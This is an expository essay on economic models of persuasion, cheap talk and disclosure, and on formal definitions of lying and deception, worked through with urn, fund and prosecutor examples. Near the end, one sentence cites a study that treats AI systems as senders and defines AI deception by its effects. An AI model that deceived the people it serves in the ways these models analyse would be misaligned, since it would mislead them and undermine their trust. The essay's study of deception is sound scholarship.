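# Bayesian receivers in models of persuasion and cheap talk, and how people actually draw inferences

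## What do these models assume about the person who receives the message?

Strategic communication is the part of economics that deals with people who tell others things to influence their decisions. In the standard case, an adviser knows more than the person he advises and wants something different. For example, a fund salesman knows whether a fund suits his customer, but he earns a commission if she buys it, whether or not it suits her. She knows about the commission, and she knows that he has studied the fund and she hasn't.

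*Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) treats why a receiver would listen to a sender at all as the central puzzle of the subject. Any answer depends on what the receiver already knows, what she knows about the sender, and how well she reasons. Economists usually assume that she knows a great deal in both respects and reasons very well. These assumptions matter for any claim that a message misled someone. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) points out that the accepted meaning of words is enough to identify a lie, but identifying deception requires a model of how the audience interprets the message.

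### One update, done by hand

Modellers call the salesman the sender and the customer the receiver. The state is the fact that matters for her decision but that she does not know, here whether the fund suits her. The message is what the sender tells her. Her prior is the probability she gives each possible state before she hears the message, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards.

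*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) uses a simple game in which a ball is drawn at random from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The sender learns the ball's colour, but the receiver doesn't. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses the colour correctly, while the sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever the colour. Her prior for red is 1/3, so if the sender stays silent for reasons unrelated to the ball, she guesses blue.

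Now suppose he says "red" for every red ball and for one in four blue balls. In twelve typical draws, four balls are red and eight are blue, so he says "red" six times, and the ball is red in four of them. When she hears "red", the chance that the ball is red is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and she should guess red. When she hears "blue", she can be certain the ball is blue.

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation:

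$$\mu(\theta \mid m) = \frac{\pi(m \mid \theta)\,\mu_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi(m \mid \theta')\,\mu_0(\theta')}$$

Here $\theta$ is a state, $\mu_0$ is the prior, and $\pi(m \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the sender sends message $m$ in state $\theta$. Together, these message probabilities are the sender's signalling scheme. The left-hand side, which gives a posterior for each message, is the receiver's belief function.

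How far the receiver should discount the word "red" depends entirely on how often the sender says it about blue balls. If he says "red" for every red ball and for a share $x$ of the blue ones, the formula reduces to a posterior of $1/(1+2x)$ after "red". If he is honest ($x=0$), she becomes certain that the ball is red. Her posterior is 2/3 at $x=1/4$ and 1/2 at $x=1/2$. At $x=1$, where he says "red" every time, she stays at her prior of 1/3.

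The receiver's posteriors must also average to her prior. With $x=1/4$, her posterior is 2/3 in half of the draws and 0 in the other half, which averages to her prior of 1/3. Little's intuition is that a receiver who expected the message to raise her belief on average should have raised it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors with this property Bayes-plausible. A sender can therefore raise a Bayesian's belief with some messages only by lowering it with others.

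### Three kinds of game

Which game the sender and receiver are playing depends on whether the sender can misreport what he knows and whether he can commit to a signalling scheme. Committing means that he fixes the scheme before he learns the state, lets the receiver see it, and cannot depart from it later.

Fréchette and colleagues use a single game in which the sender's commitment and the rules on language vary separately. The sender first announces a scheme for what he will say about the colour of a ball. He then learns the colour and may secretly revise the scheme. Finally, the receiver gets a message and guesses the colour. The message comes from the announced scheme with probability $\rho$ and from the secret revision otherwise, so $\rho$ measures how committed the sender is to his announcement. He can say "red", say "blue" or send an empty message, but under the stricter language rule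 he may not name the wrong colour. The three main families of models are special cases of this game.

| Family | Can the sender misreport? | Can the sender commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Yes | No ($\rho=0$) |
| Disclosure | No, but he can withhold | No ($\rho=0$) |
| Bayesian persuasion | Yes, at the rates he has announced | Yes ($\rho=1$) |

The table leaves out a sender who can commit but cannot misreport. In theory he does exactly as well as one who can do both, because he can send the empty message whenever the other would say "red".

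A salesman's ordinary conversation with a customer is cheap talk. He chooses his words after seeing the facts, she can't check them, and they have no direct effect on his payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the founding model, in which a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do.

In a disclosure game, the sender can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Sobel models this as an ordinary message game with a penalty for false claims so large that no sender would make one. The sender can still make vague statements, as long as they are true.

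Bayesian persuasion covers senders who set up a source of information and must accept its results. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the example of a school's grading policy. The policy must be public, so that employers know how the school turns ability into grades, but the school may already know each student's ability when it adopts the policy. A scheme may label some blue balls "red", at a rate the receiver knows, but the sender can't change the label afterward. The "yes" in the table is therefore consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow's description of a sender who can't distort or conceal a result once it exists.

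The name "Bayesian persuasion" suggests that only this family has Bayesian receivers, when all three do. For this reason, Little objects to the name and prefers to speak of persuasion with and without commitment. Kamenica treats "information design" as a synonym but notes that people use it more when the designer is a social planner or when several receivers interact.

### Equilibrium

The receiver sees the sender's scheme only when he commits to it. In cheap talk and disclosure, modellers give her knowledge of his scheme by considering only equilibria. They usually use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Little breaks into three conditions. The sender's message is best for him in every state, given how the receiver responds. The receiver's action is best for her after every message, given what she then believes. And her beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from what the sender actually does.

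The urn game under cheap-talk rules shows how to check this. If the sender reported truthfully, the receiver would believe him, and he would then do better to say "red" when the ball is blue, so honesty fails the first condition. Suppose instead that he says "red" every time and she guesses blue whatever she hears. After hearing "red", she believes the ball is red with probability 1/3, so blue is her best guess. He has no reason to change because no message earns him anything, so these strategies meet the conditions.

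The check doesn't cover what she would believe if he said "blue", though. He never says it, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Sobel's definition asks for Bayes' rule "whenever possible", and the modeller has to choose her belief in the remaining cases. Here any belief that keeps her guessing blue will do. If the modeller decided instead that an unexpected "blue" would convince her that the ball was red, the sender would switch to saying "blue" and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

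### What the receiver has to know and do

"Bayesian receiver" is a short name for several assumptions, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

1. Her prior is correct. She knows that one ball in three is red. Modellers commonly add that the sender shares this prior, so he also knows where she starts. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, drop the shared prior and keep the players rational.

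2. She knows the sender's strategy. A general suspicion of salesmen won't do; she needs the value of $x$. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe a decision maker who interprets advice in light of the expert's bias. To do that exactly, she has to know what the bias is and how a sender with that bias behaves.

3. She updates correctly. With the right prior and the right $x$ of 1/4, she arrives at 2/3. Someone with the same two inputs who moves only half as far as she should ends up at 1/2.

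4. She attends to every message. Reading and listening cost her nothing in the standard models. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, give the receiver a private cost of processing what the sender sends, and their sender then has her attention to manage as well as her beliefs.

5. Her reasoning has no limit. When nobody shows her the sender's strategy, she has to work it out from his incentives, which depend on how he expects her to respond, which depends on what she thinks he is doing. In the disclosure version of the urn game she must see that a sender with a red ball would have shown it, so an empty message means blue. That is one step, and games with more states need more of them. This assumption tends to stay in the background. Kamenica calls the receiver's behaviour "mechanical", and the word covers a calculation over every state and every message, however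 many there are.

6. She makes the best choice given her belief. In the urn game she guesses the likelier colour. Little also uses a version in which she picks any number $a$ between 0 and 1 and loses more the further it lies from the truth (the loss is $(1-a)^2$ if the state is 1 and $a^2$ if it is 0); her best choice is then to set $a$ equal to her probability for state 1.

The last assumption doesn't determine what the receiver does when she is indifferent, so a model also needs a rule for breaking ties. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. At $x=1/2$, the message "red" leaves her belief at exactly 1/2, so this rule determines whether she guesses red.

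The items on the list should be kept separate because different failures can produce the same belief. Take the sender with $x=1/4$ again, and a receiver who wrongly thinks that two of the three balls are red. After hearing "red", she puts the probability that the ball is red at 8/9, when it should be 2/3. A second receiver knows the urn but thinks that the sender calls only one blue ball in sixteen "red". She also ends at 8/9. Their posteriors alone don't show which mistake each has made, but the first needs to learn about the urn and the second about the sender. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. The second is a misspecified receiver, one who applies the rule to a wrong model of the sender or of the world, so practice at probability would not help her.

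### Why economists start here

Modellers make these assumptions partly for convenience. If a receiver meets all six conditions, her posterior determines her action. The sender's expected payoff then depends only on the posterior he induces, so the modeller can search over Bayes-plausible distributions of posteriors. This avoids having to choose directly among all possible signalling schemes, a problem that Kamenica admits looks daunting. The step assumes that the receiver's probabilities are accurate. Among all the cases in which she gives red a probability of 2/3, the ball is red two times in three, so the modeller can use her probabilities to calculate the sender's expected payoff.

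The benchmark is the better reason, and this is more than a matter of taste.

Kamenica and Gentzkow open their paper by asking whether a sender can still gain when the receiver is a rational Bayesian who understands that he chose the information to manipulate her. In their example, a prosecutor gains even though the judge knows exactly what he is doing. The result would be trivial if the judge were gullible. Because she is rational, errors in her reasoning cannot explain the persuasion, so the sender's power must come from his control of the information.

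Little defends the assumption on similar grounds. Every model has to assume something about beliefs, and a modeller who can choose them freely can produce persuasion simply by having the receiver believe every message. People with a lot at stake also have reason to get their beliefs right. Finally, if one player holds a mistaken belief, the modeller must decide whether the other player knows it. This is awkward in practice and hard to reconcile with equilibrium concepts that rely on common knowledge of rationality.

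Little's remaining argument, that small departures from the ideal may not change the conclusions much, is shakier. In the urn example, if the sender commits to $x=1/2$, the most he can lie and still get a guess of red, he succeeds in two draws out of three. But if the receiver believes that $x$ is 0.51, her posterior after "red" is about 0.495, so she guesses blue every time and he never succeeds. If she instead has Little's sliding choice between 0 and 1, the same mistake moves her action from 0.5 to 0.495, which hardly matters. The effect of a small error therefore depends on whether her choice jumps at a threshold, and a sender who knows the threshold has good reason to bring her posterior exactly to it.

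## When does a message count as a lie, and when as deceptive?

Suppose the sender in the urn game has committed to saying "red" for one blue ball in four. The ball is blue, and he says "red". The receiver knows his scheme, so she uses Bayes' rule to raise her probability for red from 1/3 to 2/3, and wrongly guesses red. He has told her something false, though she made no error in reasoning. Some definitions count this as deception, while under others nobody can deceive a receiver who reasons this well.

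### Lying

In Sobel's definition, whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and the actual state. Suppose both players understand a message to mean "the state is in $\Theta_0$", where $\Theta_0$ is a set of states. The message is a lie if the actual state is outside $\Theta_0$, and true otherwise. It is the whole truth if $\Theta_0$ contains only the actual state. If a ball can only be red or blue, for example, "the ball is red or blue" is always true but never the whole truth. A message with no accepted meaning, such as a large bet at poker, is neither true nor a lie.

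Many philosophers also require that the speaker intend the listener to believe the false statement, as in the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. Sobel drops this requirement, so his definition counts most irony as lying. He finds some support in an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who gave people eight stories that differed in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether he meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

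On this definition, the number of lies is a poor measure of how much the receiver learns. Swapping the words "red" and "blue" in both players' strategies turns any cheap-talk equilibrium into another with the same guesses. If both players want the receiver to guess correctly and the sender has been reporting honestly, then after the swap the sender lies about every ball and the receiver still guesses every one correctly.

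### Deception

To define deception, Sobel needs the receiver's belief function, $\mu(\cdot \mid m)$. A message $m$ is deceptive in state $\theta$ if the sender has another message $n$, with $\mu(\theta \mid n) > 0$, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1,\quad \rho(\theta) = 0.$$

In words, if the beliefs that $m$ produces are those that $n$ would have produced, but with every probability multiplied by $p$ and the freed weight given to false states, then $m$ leaves the receiver further from the truth than $n$ would have. The condition $\mu(\theta \mid n) > 0$ is there because Sobel doesn't want to call any message deceptive if none could make her think the true state possible.

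With two states, $m$ is deceptive if some other message would have led the receiver to put more probability on the truth. In the urn example, she assigns blue a probability of 1/3 after hearing "red", whereas "blue" would have made her certain of it. So "red" is deceptive when the ball is blue, with $p = 1/3$ and $\rho$ placing all its weight on red.

Three states are harder. Say a customer must choose among funds A, B and C, exactly one of which suits her, and it is A. Her adviser can send three messages, which would give her these beliefs:

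| Message | A (the truth) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| $k$ | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| $n$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Message $k$ gives A better odds than $m$ does against both B and C, so $m$ is deceptive (here $p = 0.75$). Sobel proves that this comparison of odds is equivalent to his formula. Without $k$ on the menu, the customer would still give the truth, A, a higher probability after $n$ than after $m$. But $n$ lowers A's odds against C from 2.25 to 1.25, so $m$ would no longer be deceptive.

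Sobel also defines strong deception, which requires the better message to move beliefs in a straight line from where $m$ leaves them towards certainty of the truth, reducing the probability of every false state by the same proportion. The two definitions coincide when there are two states. With more states, strong deception is rare, because the beliefs after $m$, the beliefs after the better message and certainty of the truth seldom fall on one line.

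### Damage

A message is damaging in state $\theta$ if another message would have led the receiver to an action that pays her more in $\theta$. If the sender says "red" about a blue ball and the receiver guesses red, she misses the $2 she would have earned had the sender said "blue".

Deception doesn't always make the receiver worse off. Suppose the sender says "red" for three out of every four blue balls. The receiver's posterior for red after "red" is then only 0.4, so she guesses blue. When the ball is blue, the message is still deceptive, because she gives blue a probability of 0.6 when she could have been certain, but she guesses correctly after either message.

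The fund example shows why Sobel's definition does not rank messages by the probability they put on the truth. Suppose the right fund earns the customer 1 if it is A or B and 1.5 if it is C, and a wrong one earns nothing. After $m$ she buys A, which is correct. After $n$, which puts more probability on A, she expects 0.5 from A and 0.6 from C, so she buys C and gets nothing. Sobel proves a general version for receivers who have one right action in each state and earn nothing from the others. If a message is deceptive, some alternative would have left every such receiver at least as well off (setting ties aside). If it isn't deceptive, there is a set of payoffs for which it leaves her better off than any alternative would.

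Other decisions call for other measures of distance from the truth. Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, pairs each of several definitions with the class of decisions for which more deceptive beliefs are also more damaging. Four of the pairs are:

| The receiver's decision | A message is deceptive if another one would have... |
|---|---|
| Any decision at all | moved her beliefs straight towards the truth |
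| Which product to buy, with one right choice per state | improved the truth's odds against every false state |
| Whether to accept a proposal | put more probability on the correct answer |
| One with logarithmic payoffs | put more probability on the true state |

A regulator who knows less about what buyers are deciding can call fewer messages deceptive while being sure that the better message would have harmed no buyer. Sobel treats harm as a consequence of deception, while the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, includes it in the definition. Under the Commission's definition, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect on her. Including harm makes sense for the Commission because its purpose is to protect consumers. Sobel's separation is more useful for analysis because it lets us work out when false beliefs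 do harm instead of assuming that they do.

### Lies that don't deceive and truths that do

Some lies deceive nobody because everyone expects them. If every referee describes a good student as outstanding and an outstanding one as the best in a decade, an employer who knows the custom learns exactly what she would have learned from honest letters. Sobel mentions a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which a sender is penalized more the further his claim is from the truth. In its equilibrium the sender exaggerates, and the receiver still works out the state. If some receivers take claims literally, the same exaggerations deceive them.

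*Truth and Deception* (2026) assigns separate costs to lying and deceiving, and measures deception by the gap between the receiver's posterior and the sender's own expectation. In the model, the message becomes fully informative when the cost of lying is very small. A rule against false statements can therefore fail to inform the receiver.

A sender can deceive with a true statement by leaving something out or by choosing a fact that invites the wrong inference. In a disclosure game, a vague but true statement is deceptive whenever the sender could have proved the exact state. Sobel's later work includes the case of Kellogg's, which advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The company had a study to cite, but the Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false, because half the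 children in the study showed no improvement and only about a tenth showed significant gains.

A sender can even deceive by telling the truth. In an earlier model of Sobel's, a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells her the truth for a while. This deceives her about his interests, because she becomes more confident that he is on her side, and he later exploits that confidence.

### Deceiving a receiver whose beliefs are correct

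Kartik and his co-authors call a belief false only if it conflicts with the prior and the equilibrium strategies. By that standard, a receiver in a standard equilibrium never holds a false belief, so nobody deceives her. Sobel thinks this definition excludes too many cases of deception. Bluffing at poker, for example, works against opponents who know how often good players bluff.

His own definition allows a sender to deceive a receiver whose beliefs are right on average, because he judges each message in the state where the sender sends it. In the twelve draws from the urn, the sender says "red" about four red balls and two blue ones, so a receiver who has heard only the word "red" should believe the ball is red with probability 2/3. But the sender knows which balls are blue. When he says "red" about one of them, her belief ends up further from what he knows than if he had said "blue", so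 he deceives her in two of the twelve draws.

She can't identify those two draws. She could avoid being deceived by ignoring him, but then she would guess blue every time and be right in only eight draws, instead of the ten she gets right by listening. So a receiver may knowingly prefer a scheme that sometimes deceives her to one that gives her no information. Sobel makes the same point about equilibria. This is a reason not to judge how badly a receiver is doing by how often she is deceived.

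### Comparing the message with the prior

Other writers compare the receiver's posterior with her prior. The most influential is the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who avoids any reference to intention because his book *Signals* (2010) covers communication among organisms as simple as bacteria. He says a signal misleads if it "moves the probability of a state in the wrong direction" (quoted in Fallis and Lewis 2019, *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*), either by lowering the probability of the true state or by raising that of a false one. For deception, he also requires that the sender send such signals systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. He measures the sender's gain and the receiver's loss against what each would have got if the receiver had known the state.

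The two approaches can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose 30 of every 100 funds suit a customer, and an analyst rates each fund "strong", "fair" or "poor" at rates she knows:

| Rating | Suitable funds | Unsuitable funds | Her posterior for "suitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fair | 15 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 6 | 54 | 0.1 |

An analyst rates a suitable fund "fair". This raises the receiver's probability that the fund is suitable from 0.3 to 0.5, and lowers the probability that it is unsuitable from 0.7 to 0.5. Both changes are towards the truth, so by Skyrms's comparison the message does not mislead, and so does not deceive. But a rating of "strong" would have raised the probability that the fund is suitable to 0.9. Sobel's formula therefore holds with $p = 5/9$, since $5/9 \times 0.9 = 0.5$, and by his definition the message is deceptive.

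Both verdicts are defensible, because they concern different complaints. The customer can complain that the analyst had a better message and didn't send it, but not that the rating left her worse informed than before. Fallis and Lewis reserve the word "deceive" for messages that leave someone worse informed. In *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), Fallis had already separated misleading someone from failing to leave her as well informed as she could have been, but he was willing to call both deception. With Lewis, he describes the latter as keeping someone in the dark, which may be sneaky without being deceptive. Sobel's definition covers both, which makes it demanding. Under it, a doctor who gives a patient a kindly, partial account of her illness deceives her if a fuller account would have brought her closer to the truth.

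Sobel objects to using the prior as the baseline for two reasons. First, it can make a sender responsible for beliefs he didn't affect. If a receiver will reach the same belief whatever he says, and that belief is further from the truth than her prior, every message counts as deceptive. Second, it can leave him with no way to avoid deceiving her, whereas on Sobel's definition a sender with finitely many messages always has one that isn't deceptive.

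### What Fallis and Lewis change

Another problem with Skyrms's test is that it can count true information as misleading when there are three or more states. Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the ball is under the first cup, the probability of a false state, the second cup, has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. By Skyrms's second condition you have been misled, even though you only ruled out an empty cup.

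Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's whole set of probabilities less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to score accuracy, but every measure that Fallis and Lewis consider gives the right answer in the cups example. Their proposal also undermines Skyrms's counterexample to Kant's view that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms described a game in which, he argued, every signal deceives. Fallis and Lewis point out that each signal in this game only eliminates a false state, so none of them misleads by their standard.

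Fallis and Lewis accept an awkward consequence of their account. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimicry, a flash tells a male only that some female is there, either a mate or a predator. That is true, so on their account the flash doesn't mislead him. Sobel's definition also implies that the predator doesn't deceive him if her only alternative is to stay dark, because darkness would have convinced him that no female was there. Many people will think a definition is wrong if it implies that this predator deceives nobody. Fallis and Lewis seem to have come to agree, since their later paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* gives a new account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead.

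They also tighten the requirement that the sender benefit. To separate deception from accident, they require that the benefit help explain why the misleading signal persists. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, when he would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. This meets Skyrms's condition, but an uninformative signal would have earned the sender 12. Evolution or learning would therefore eliminate the misleading signal, and its appearance may just be a mistake. They drop the condition that the receiver must lose, because it does not help explain why the signal is sent and would exclude white lies.

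### Deception inside a fair bargain

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez (2019) accepts that Skyrms has captured part of what people mean by deception, but objects to the conclusion that the sender is exploiting the receiver.

Martínez's example is a game of Skyrms's with three equally likely states. The receiver's favourite act differs between states 1 and 2, but in each it gives her a payoff of 10 and the sender 2. A compromise act gives her 8 and the sender 10 in both of these states. In state 3, one act gives both players 10. Among the efficient arrangements, the sender's average payoff ranges from 4.7 to 10 and the receiver's from 8.7 to 10. Martínez constructs a scheme exactly halfway between the extremes, where the sender averages 7.3 and the receiver 9.3.

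The players can run this scheme with one signal for each act. After the signal for the compromise, the receiver assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to the three states. When the sender uses this signal in state 2, the receiver's probability for the true state falls from 1/3 to 0.3. The sender gets 10 instead of 2, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. This counts as deception by Skyrms's test. Martínez calculates that the signal also misleads on three standard measures of accuracy, so the correction by Fallis and Lewis doesn't change the verdict. Yet the two players could have designed the scheme together as a fair division. Martínez concludes that one can't detect manipulation from single signals, because each is only part of an arrangement that serves both sides.

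Sobel's 2020 definition does not count this signal as deceptive. The only other signal that leaves state 2, the true state, possible would give state 2 a probability of 0.41, but would also raise the probability of state 3 from 0 to 0.59. The odds of the true state would improve against one false state and worsen against the other. The signal is deceptive under the logarithmic version in the table of decisions above, where only the probability of the true state counts. So the objection applies to only some of Sobel's definitions.

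Martínez is right that a misleading signal can belong to a fair bargain. The urn receiver who is right ten times in twelve is in a similar position. But this is more a reason to distinguish deception from exploitation than to deny that the signal misleads. His halfway scheme also isn't an equilibrium, as he acknowledges. At least one player would gain by departing from it, so the two would need some way to hold each other to the bargain.

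### When the sender can avoid misleading

Sobel's second objection to the prior is much weaker when the receiver is Bayesian. Her posteriors average to her prior, so in any state at least one message leaves the true state at least as probable as it was before. A sender who can send any message in any state can therefore always avoid lowering the probability she assigns to the truth. The analyst can do this by saying "strong" or "fair" when the fund is suitable and "poor" when it is unsuitable.

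Suppose half of all funds are good, half of the good ones have a certificate, and a seller can show a certificate only if his fund has one. If every seller who has a certificate shows it, then among 100 funds, the silent sellers have 25 good ones and 50 bad ones. Silence therefore lowers the buyer's probability that a fund is good from 1/2 to 1/3. When a seller's fund is good but has no certificate, his silence misleads the buyer relative to the prior, but it isn't deceptive in Sobel's sense, because he has no better message available.

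The guarantee fails for biased receivers, even when the sender can say anything. A customer might, for example, take any approach from an analyst as a bad sign. Her probability that the fund is suitable starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.25 after "strong", 0.2 after "fair" and 0.1 after "poor". If the fund is suitable, every rating moves her away from the truth, so the analyst misleads her whatever he says, measured against her prior. Under Sobel's definition, only "fair" and "poor" are deceptive. That definition looks better here for deciding what to hold the analyst responsible for, since he can choose his message but not her suspicion. The prior is the better baseline for judging whether she should have listened at all.

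### The same message for three receivers

We can't reach a verdict with either approach until we specify the belief function. To see why, we can return to the blue ball that the sender calls "red", under the scheme that mislabels one blue ball in four, and change only the listener.

| Receiver | Probability of blue after "red" | After "blue" | Deceptive? | Damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who knows the scheme | 1/3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
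| Literal believer | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who ignores messages | 2/3 | 2/3 | No | No |

The sender has lied to all three. The literal believer ends up certain of something false, and the Bayesian keeps some doubt. The third receiver keeps her prior whatever she hears, so no message could have brought her closer to the truth, and her guess of blue happens to be right. If the sender had called every blue ball "red" and every red ball "blue", the Bayesian would have correctly inferred from "red" that the ball was blue, and the sender would have deceived only the literal believer.

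Even a definition of deception that leaves out intention depends on how the receiver reads the signal. *AI Deception* (2025), which treats AI systems as senders, defines deception by its effects, so that no one has to attribute intentions to a model. Those effects include false beliefs in the receiver, which cannot be identified without knowing how she reads the signal.

Sobel judges deception by the beliefs that the sender expects the receiver to form. A sender who misjudges his audience can then try to deceive and fail, or mislead people without meaning to. A regulator who can't observe either person's expectations needs a substitute, and the Federal Trade Commission uses a reasonable consumer. Sobel notes that a reasonable consumer might be fully rational or might simply believe what she is told. An inflated claim that every rational buyer discounts deceives only the second kind, so whether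 the seller has broken the rule depends on which kind the regulator has in mind.

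## How far can a sender who commits in advance steer a perfect Bayesian?

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit to a signalling scheme can gain at least as much from a Bayesian receiver as he could with any other form of communication, including cheap talk and disclosure. Their model therefore sets an upper limit on what any sender can gain by communicating with a receiver who reasons perfectly.

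Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor earns 1 for every conviction, whether the defendant is guilty or not. He chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and the law makes him report the full result. American law comes fairly close to this. In *Brady v. Maryland* the Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the evidence against the accused.

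The outcomes can be the same even if the sender has no duty to report everything he learns. Kamenica describes a model in which the sender publicly chooses how much he will learn, then plays a disclosure game with what he finds.

### The prosecutor's best investigation

Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does better with tests that incriminate every guilty defendant and some innocent ones too. If they incriminate a share $x$ of the innocent, the judge's posterior for guilt after an incriminating result is

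$$\frac{30}{30+70x},$$

which is at least 1/2 as long as $x$ is no more than 3/7. At $x = 3/7$ the tests incriminate 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and she convicts all 60.

No scheme gets the prosecutor convictions for more than 60% of defendants. The judge convicts after a given result only if at least half of the defendants with that result are guilty, so the prosecutor needs at least one guilty defendant for every innocent one the judge convicts, and only 30% of defendants are guilty. Under the prosecutor's best scheme, the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent.

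Under this scheme the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits. If the tests cleared some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could design them to incriminate those defendants too, which would add convictions and make an incriminating result more convincing. When she convicts, she thinks the probability of guilt is exactly 50%. If it were higher, the prosecutor could have the tests incriminate more innocent defendants and she would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both properties. They suggest that a car salesman might similarly tell some customers that a car isn't for them, so that the rest become just willing to buy.

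### Which beliefs a sender can produce

The judge's posterior is 0 in 40 cases and 1/2 in the other 60, which averages to her prior of 0.3, so the scheme is Bayes-plausible. Every scheme has to be, by Bayes' rule. If message $m$ has overall probability $\Pr(m)$, multiplying the posterior for state $\theta$ by $\Pr(m)$ gives $\pi(m \mid \theta)\,\mu_0(\theta)$. Summing over messages,

$$\sum_m \Pr(m)\,\mu(\theta \mid m) = \mu_0(\theta)\sum_m \pi(m \mid \theta) = \mu_0(\theta),$$

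because the message probabilities in any one state add up to 1.

The converse is what makes the property useful. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can produce any Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors. If he wants message $m$ to occur with probability $\tau_m$ and to leave the receiver with the posterior $\mu_m$, he should send it in state $\theta$ with probability

$$\pi(m \mid \theta) = \frac{\mu_m(\theta)\,\tau_m}{\mu_0(\theta)}.$$

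The prosecutor wants the judge to have a posterior of 0.5 in 60% of cases. Using the formula, he incriminates an innocent defendant with probability $0.5 \times 0.6/0.7 = 3/7$ and a guilty one with probability $0.5 \times 0.6/0.3 = 1$, which is the same scheme as before. Because the judge is Bayesian, her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3, but the prosecutor can choose any distribution of posteriors with that average.

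### Concavification

With two states, we can find the best scheme on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief in guilt, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff when the judge acts on that belief. The payoff is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A scheme with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior. Its average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the line joining those points.

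The prosecutor therefore wants the line that is highest at the prior, 0.3. Full disclosure joins the point at belief 0 to the point at belief 1, giving a line with height 0.3 at the prior. Joining the points at 0 and 0.5 gives a steeper line, with height 0.6 at the prior. Starting that line from a belief of 0.1 instead of 0 would lower its height at the prior to 0.5.

Repeating the exercise for every prior traces out the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph. The curve's height at the prior is the most the sender can get, and he gains from persuasion wherever the curve lies above the payoff graph. Here the curve rises as $2\mu$ up to a belief of 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the prosecutor gains at every prior between 0 and 0.5. Above 0.5 he gains nothing, because the judge would convict anyway.

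The sender should reveal nothing if the payoff graph is concave and everything if it is convex. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician. The politician sets policy at her best estimate of the socially optimal level. The lobbyist's ideal policy gives weight $\alpha$ to that level and the remaining weight to a fixed, extreme policy. The lobbyist should fund a fully revealing study if $\alpha$ is above 1/2 and no study if it is below 1/2. How extreme the fixed policy is doesn't matter, because it changes his expected payoff by the same amount whichever study he funds.

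A slanted study is never the lobbyist's only best choice in this example. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest three explanations: the intended audience isn't fully rational, the lobbyists can't commit not to tamper with the results, or their payoffs differ from those in the example.

### What the judge is guaranteed

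The judge's expected payoff from any fixed action is a straight line in her belief. Convicting earns her $\mu$ and acquitting earns her $1-\mu$. Since she takes the better of the two, the best payoff she can attain is $U(\mu) = \max\{\mu,\, 1-\mu\}$, which is V-shaped. With more actions, $U$ is the highest of several straight lines, and a curve of this kind is always convex. The average height of points on a convex curve is never less than the curve's height at their average position. Because her posteriors average to her prior,

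$$\sum_m \tau_m\, U(\mu_m) \;\ge\; U(\mu_0).$$

If a Bayesian receiver knows the rule the sender uses to choose his messages, free information can't lower her expected payoff, no matter how hostile he is, because she could always ignore the message and do what she would have done without it.

For 100 defendants, the judge's record looks like this:

| Investigation | Convicted | Acquitted | Correct verdicts |
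|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 30 guilty, 70 innocent | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 30 guilty, 30 innocent | 40 innocent | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 guilty | 70 innocent | 100 |

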